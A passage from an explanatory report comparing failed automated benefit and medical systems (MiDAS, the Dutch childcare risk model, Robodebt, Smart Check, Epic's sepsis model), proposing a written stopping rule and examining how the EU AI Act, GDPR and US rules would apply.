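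The number of people with a claim may also grow. In November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the state had acted unlawfully towards one victim's children, because it could have foreseen that years of debt recovery would harm them. *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026) describes this as an interim judgment.

Australia's Robodebt scheme affected the most people. The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019. According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment, it had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 people and agreed to refund it. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs, an average of about A$260 for each of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had shown how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

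| | Michigan | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the practice | August 2015 | October to November 2019 | November 2019 |
| People | Over 3,000 paid, of about 40,000 wrongly accused | 43,753 recognised, of over 69,000 applicants | About 433,000 with unlawful debts |
| Money | $20 million settlement | €6.9 billion by the end of 2025 | A$751 million in refunds, plus A$112 million and A$475 million in compensation |
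| Time taken | Over 8 years to the settlement payments | Over 6 years to assess all applications; extra claims until at least the end of 2027 | Nearly 6 years to the second settlement |

The sums are not directly comparable because the Dutch figures cover the entire childcare benefits scandal, of which the risk model was only one part, and include far more than payments to parents, while Michigan's figure covers a single lawsuit. The delays are easier to compare. In all three countries, they were longer than the operator would have needed to test the system properly before launch.

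### A written stopping rule

An operator can shorten both the shutdown and the repair by deciding before launch what will make it stop. For Michigan's fraud findings, the rule might have looked like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | At least three wrong findings in a weekly sample of five, confirmed by a second sample; or at least 15 losses in the first 20 appeals; or a written legal objection that has gone unanswered for 30 days |
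| What stops | Automated fraud findings, and collection of every debt they created; benefit payments continue |
| Authority | A named official outside the project, with a deputy, who must act within two working days |
| Fallback | Investigators decide cases from the evidence, starting with the strongest, and nobody else is accused |
| Restart | Only after a new back-test meets a pass mark set in advance |
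| Records | The rule behind each decision, the evidence, every notice and reply, and every payment collected |

The numerical triggers come from the audit and appeal checks described earlier. Legal objections need their own trigger because a system can be unlawful without having an unusual error rate, especially if the people who check its decisions follow the same faulty policy. The 30 days also give managers time to answer unfounded objections.

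The official with the authority to stop a system should not depend on the project's success. Moffett-Massey, who was responsible for MiDAS, had that authority for 16 months before she used it. Someone outside the project may understand the software less well and might stop it over a misunderstanding. The fixed triggers reduce that risk, as does the operator's ability to reverse a pause.

Stopping a system can also be risky. If a hospital turns off a useful sepsis alert, some patients may get treatment later. A committee of clinicians like the University of Michigan's should decide whether to turn it off, because it can tell whether an increase in alerts reflects a broken model or sicker patients.

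The fallback has to fit the staff available. MiDAS issued about 700 fraud findings a week, and fully investigating them at the 9.11 hours per case allowed in the federal audit programme would have required more than 180 investigators. A team of 20 could have handled about 77 cases a week. The agency would therefore have had to leave most flagged cases alone. The fallback rule should state this in advance, because a manager facing a backlog may otherwise let staff approve findings without reading them. Ignoring fraud also carries risk. The same agency paid billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the pandemic, according to Bridge Michigan, although its account does not link those losses to the end of the automated findings.

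Before launch, the operator should also practise the shutdown on test data. Staff switch off only the function that makes accusations, then check that accusations stop, payments still go out and no debt collection continues elsewhere in the software. In Michigan, this exercise would have shown that the debt team could not stop collecting.

Agencies have to keep the records after the system is withdrawn. Michigan made its settlement payments more than ten years after the first automated findings, and the Dutch repayment operation will still be running 14 years after the model's first use. The Dutch office had already lost some of the model's early data when the ministry tried to analyse it. Storing personal data for a long time carries risks, so the operator should keep these files apart from the live system and restrict access to people handling appeals, audits and refunds. Each person's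 file should include the date and amount of every sum collected, so that the agency can calculate a refund without asking the victim to prove the amount.

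## What the law now requires after launch

In December 2026, an agency can usually launch a fraud system lawfully without a stopping rule like this one. European and American law includes duties to monitor such systems, assess their risks and keep people in charge of them. But the European Union has postponed its most detailed duties, and few American duties require anyone to count wrong decisions.

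### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts unemployment, housing and family benefits, social assistance and childcare as essential benefits. One of its examples, a tool that flags benefit applications so that a case handler can investigate possible fraud, resembles Smart Check. The Commission considers this tool high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

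A system keeps its classification even if a person makes the final decision. The system's developer, which the Act calls the provider, can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. Tax relief does not count as a benefit, so a model that selected applications for tax relief would fall outside this category even if it worked like the Dutch one.

Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft guidance was due by 2 February 2026 but appeared in May. It covers only classification, and guidance on how to comply is to follow.

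### Would Michigan's rules count as AI?

The Act applies only to systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Michigan's agency wrote all of MiDAS's rules, so it would seem to be excluded.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) makes this less certain. It excludes software that follows fixed human-programmed rules, such as a database filter. It includes expert systems, such as early medical diagnosis programs, which reach a conclusion by chaining together rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. MiDAS also chained rules together, and its conclusions concerned a claimant's state of mind. But elsewhere the guidelines mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". The Irish Council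 for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the guidelines add to the confusion. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

MiDAS probably falls outside the definition because it matched a questionnaire answer to an outcome on a short list, which is closer to filtering a database than to making a diagnosis.

It is also unclear whether simple statistical models count as AI. The guidelines exclude systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, and a passage on excluded systems mentions logistic regression, the method behind version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. But the guidelines also list fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI, so a model that learned from past cases most likely counts.

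If all five systems were operating in the EU, the Act would probably treat them like this:

| System | AI under the Act? | High-risk use? |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Probably not | Yes, unemployment benefit |
| Dutch risk model | Probably | Yes, childcare and rent benefit |
| Smart Check | Yes | Yes, social assistance |
| 2020 grading model | Doubtful, since people designed the formula | Yes, evaluating what students have learned |
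| Epic sepsis model | Version 2 yes, version 1 probably | Probably, as a medical device |

The Act would therefore be least likely to cover the system that did the most harm. An agency could also avoid its duties by replacing a learned model with hand-written rules, even if the rules were no more accurate.

### The postponed dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a week before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system that a public authority already uses on 2 December 2027 has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly before then.

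An agency that switches on a fraud model in November 2027 could therefore run it for 32 months before the duties apply, longer than the 22 months during which Michigan made automated fraud decisions.

The EU gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By that month they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. The delay also leaves people subject to these systems without the Act's protection for longer.

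Two changes that affect public agencies already apply. Operators used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge and need not guarantee any particular level. The Omnibus also lets operators process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias if no other data will do, but it does not require them to check for bias. They must protect the data, delete them afterwards and not share them. An outside auditor would therefore have to work as the journalists did in Amsterdam, where the city ran the tests and gave them only the totals.

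### What the EU duties would have caught

Once the high-risk duties apply, the main ones will work like this:

| Duty | What must be measured | Who sees the result | Would it have exposed the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Accuracy, against thresholds set in advance | The provider, and regulators on request; operators receive the accuracy figures | In Michigan, yes, if the test used investigated cases |
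| Checks on training data | Whether the data represent the people concerned, and possible bias | The provider, and regulators on request | In the Netherlands, probably |
| Monitoring by the provider | Performance over the system's lifetime | The provider, and regulators on request | For Epic's model, only if hospitals sent in outcomes |
| Monitoring by the operator | No set measure; the operator follows the provider's instructions | The provider and the regulator, if a risk appears | In Michigan, probably not |
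| Human oversight | Nothing | Nobody outside the agency | In Michigan, partly |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | No error rate | The regulator, with a summary in an EU database | In Amsterdam, no |

The check on training data is the most promising. The Act requires providers to look for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as they did when the Dutch model was trained on claims it had selected. A provider who followed this rule carefully in 2013 would have had to ask why so many of the training cases came from a fraud blacklist and a watch list. But the benefits office built its own model, so it would have been checking itself. According to the European Union's amending regulation, biometric systems are the only listed use that currently involves an outside assessment body.

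The Omnibus replaced the planned compulsory template for providers' monitoring plans with a voluntary one, which the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish. This sensibly lets a hospital supplier and a benefits office write very different plans, but it also lets a provider write one that never samples the system's decisions for errors.

Operators must monitor a system according to its instructions and suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk. In the MiDAS case, the director thought the software was doing what the agency had asked of it, so without an error rate, this duty would have given her no reason to act.

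Under the Act's oversight duty, the people in charge must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output. This would have ruled out logic trees that forced examiners to find fraud. The Act also calls for reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to test them by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many they reject.

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal introduction to the Act, explains that public authorities must assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. The assessment describes how and how often the authority will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the authority will do if something goes wrong. The last item comes closest to a written stopping rule, but an authority could satisfy it with a sentence about its complaints procedure.

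### When does selecting someone for a check become a decision?

European data protection law already applies, whatever technique a system uses. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A European agency that copied MiDAS would need a law authorising its automated fraud decisions, with safeguards such as the right to have a person review the case.

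It is less clear whether the article also covers risk selection, where a score only determines whose claims staff check. If it does, a Dutch agency would need specific legislation to use such scores, because Dutch law has no general permission for automated decisions based on profiling. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

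Drouen and colleagues describe the Dutch debate that followed. In 2024 the government's lawyers advised that risk selection can probably be an automated decision. That October the data protection authority took the narrower view that an agency needs no specific law if any consequences for the person begin only after meaningful human intervention.

On that test, the childcare benefits model would very likely have needed its own legislation. New applicants it selected got no money until a caseworker had finished checking, so the harm began before any human judgement. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the model ran for another 18 months. Proposing a specific law would have brought the model before parliament, where members could have asked about the citizenship indicator. Paying applicants during the check would have been a simpler way to satisfy the rule and would have prevented much of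 the harm.

The authority also expects agencies to do the following:

- investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination beforehand, and check for it regularly afterwards
- make sure that selection has no other significant effects, such as a score that follows someone into other files
- make it possible for people to know that they were selected

Drouen and colleagues asked 86 public bodies about these safeguards and received 36 complete answers, so their findings are only indicative. All eleven bodies they interviewed reviewed their tools in some way after launch, but some checked only that the software still worked technically. The bodies generally had not explicitly considered discrimination when developing and managing the tools, and some were still compiling a list of the tools they used.

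Most of the bodies appeared to satisfy Article 22, although the researchers did not examine the tools in use. Many staff said that a person's selection had no effect on how the caseworker handled the file. There is some reason to doubt this, because the benefits office's own files show that caseworkers marked selected claimants for different handling more often than other claimants. An agency can test whether selection affects handling by adding randomly chosen claims to caseworkers' lists without identifying them, then comparing how caseworkers treat similar claims.

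### The Dutch algorithm register

The Dutch government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022, but no law required agencies to use it. Agencies write their own entries, which describe a system's purpose, the data it uses, who reviews its output and which impact assessments the agency has completed. The AI Act will add a compulsory EU database for high-risk systems.

A register can expose a questionable input before anyone measures an error. The tax administration denied that the childcare model used nationality, and if a public register had listed the model's indicators in 2017, a journalist or parent could have disproved this within minutes. But the same officials would have written the entry and might have left nationality out.

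Registers are worse at exposing errors. The Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check has a section on risk management but none for measured results. Three years after the pilot ended, the entry still includes the city's promise to monitor the model closely during the pilot.

### American rules on fraud findings

MiDAS violated a federal rule that predated it. Under the Social Security Act, state unemployment agencies receive federal funding only if they have procedures for paying people what they are owed and giving them a fair hearing. In 2015, the Department of Labor interpreted this to mean that an agency must establish the facts itself before it finds fraud. A computer match can justify investigating a claimant, but it does not prove fraud.

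The rule could have prevented the harm, but it did not expose it because it did not require agencies to report how they reached their findings. The department objected only when the system had been running for almost two years. A monthly count of fraud findings issued without a person examining the case would have been enough to expose the harm, and the agency could have produced it from its own case records in the first month.

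Michigan later changed its law. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes the change as a ban on fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. The statute also requires an agency employee to examine the facts and decide independently whether the violation was intentional. These rules would have stopped the night-time decisions and, if the agency had let examiners decide independently, the use of logic trees that bound them.

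The statute would have done less to prevent errors from averaged wages, because an examiner who trusts the averages can examine the file, decide independently and still be wrong. It does not require the agency to measure how often this happens, so only a claimant who appeals, and the judge, would see the mistake.

### Federal agencies and hospitals

In April 2025, the White House's budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it while it is in use, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the impact assessment. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using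 the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

The memorandum's requirement is closer to a stopping rule than anything in the AI Act because it specifies the consequence of failing. But an agency may set its own measures and grant its own waivers, and outsiders see mainly an inventory of systems and summaries of the waivers. The memorandum does not bind state agencies or cover systems that follow only human-defined rules, so it would not have applied to MiDAS for both reasons.

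The law could apply to the Veterans Health Administration's risk score, if staff rely on it mainly to decide who gets extra care. Regular testing would have shown the fall in the score's positive predictive value (PPV), if the agency had not relied on the area under the curve (AUC) alone.

Two other federal rules affect hospitals. One, from 2024, requires suppliers of certified patient record software to show hospitals how they developed and tested the prediction models they supply. Had it applied in 2019, a hospital considering Epic's sepsis model would have learned more about the patients in its training data, but Epic would still have given the hospital the figures that Michigan's doctors later failed to reproduce. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping this requirement, so whether it still applies depends on the outcome.

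The second rule has applied since May 2025 and covers discrimination. Hospitals that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. This applies to hand-written rules as well as learned models. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used age, so a hospital would have had to look into it. But a hospital could comply while using a model that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, if it missed them equally in every group.

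Neither rule requires a hospital to test a model on its own patients. The Food and Drug Administration came closer in 2022, when it advised that software warning of a time-critical condition such as sepsis is a medical device, and so can require evidence before sale. By then, hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's model.

### The objection about paperwork

Critics say such duties produce little besides documents. Amsterdam is a good test because the city did far more of this work than most operators would. The Algorithm Register lists assessments of the effects on privacy and human rights, a separate AI impact assessment, an information security check and an ethics guide. The city also followed the national audit office's framework for algorithms. None of these steps predicted that the pilot would flag too many people or that the bias would reverse.

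Most of these documents record what an agency intends to do, and the agency writes them before it has live results. They also take time and money that could have gone into a longer pilot. Worse, they can make a system look safer than it is, because the register shows the city's outdated claims for Smart Check next to a list of completed assessments.

But the same city stopped the system after one pilot, before it could affect tens of thousands of people. As part of its preparations, the city ran the test that found the first model's bias, and it kept records that let journalists rerun the analysis two years later. The Dutch benefits office kept so little documentation that the ministry could not reconstruct the first year of the office's model. Drouen and colleagues treat orderly records as a precondition for complying with the GDPR.

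The objection is right about assessments that end at launch. An authority that completed the same paperwork as Amsterdam but skipped the pilot would have launched a biased system. Records of live results are different, because a regulator or journalist can compare them with what the agency promised. Lawmakers could require every register entry to give the number of people flagged, the share of a random sample that the system got wrong, and the date of that sample. Amsterdam has known since 2023 how many people Smart Check flagged.
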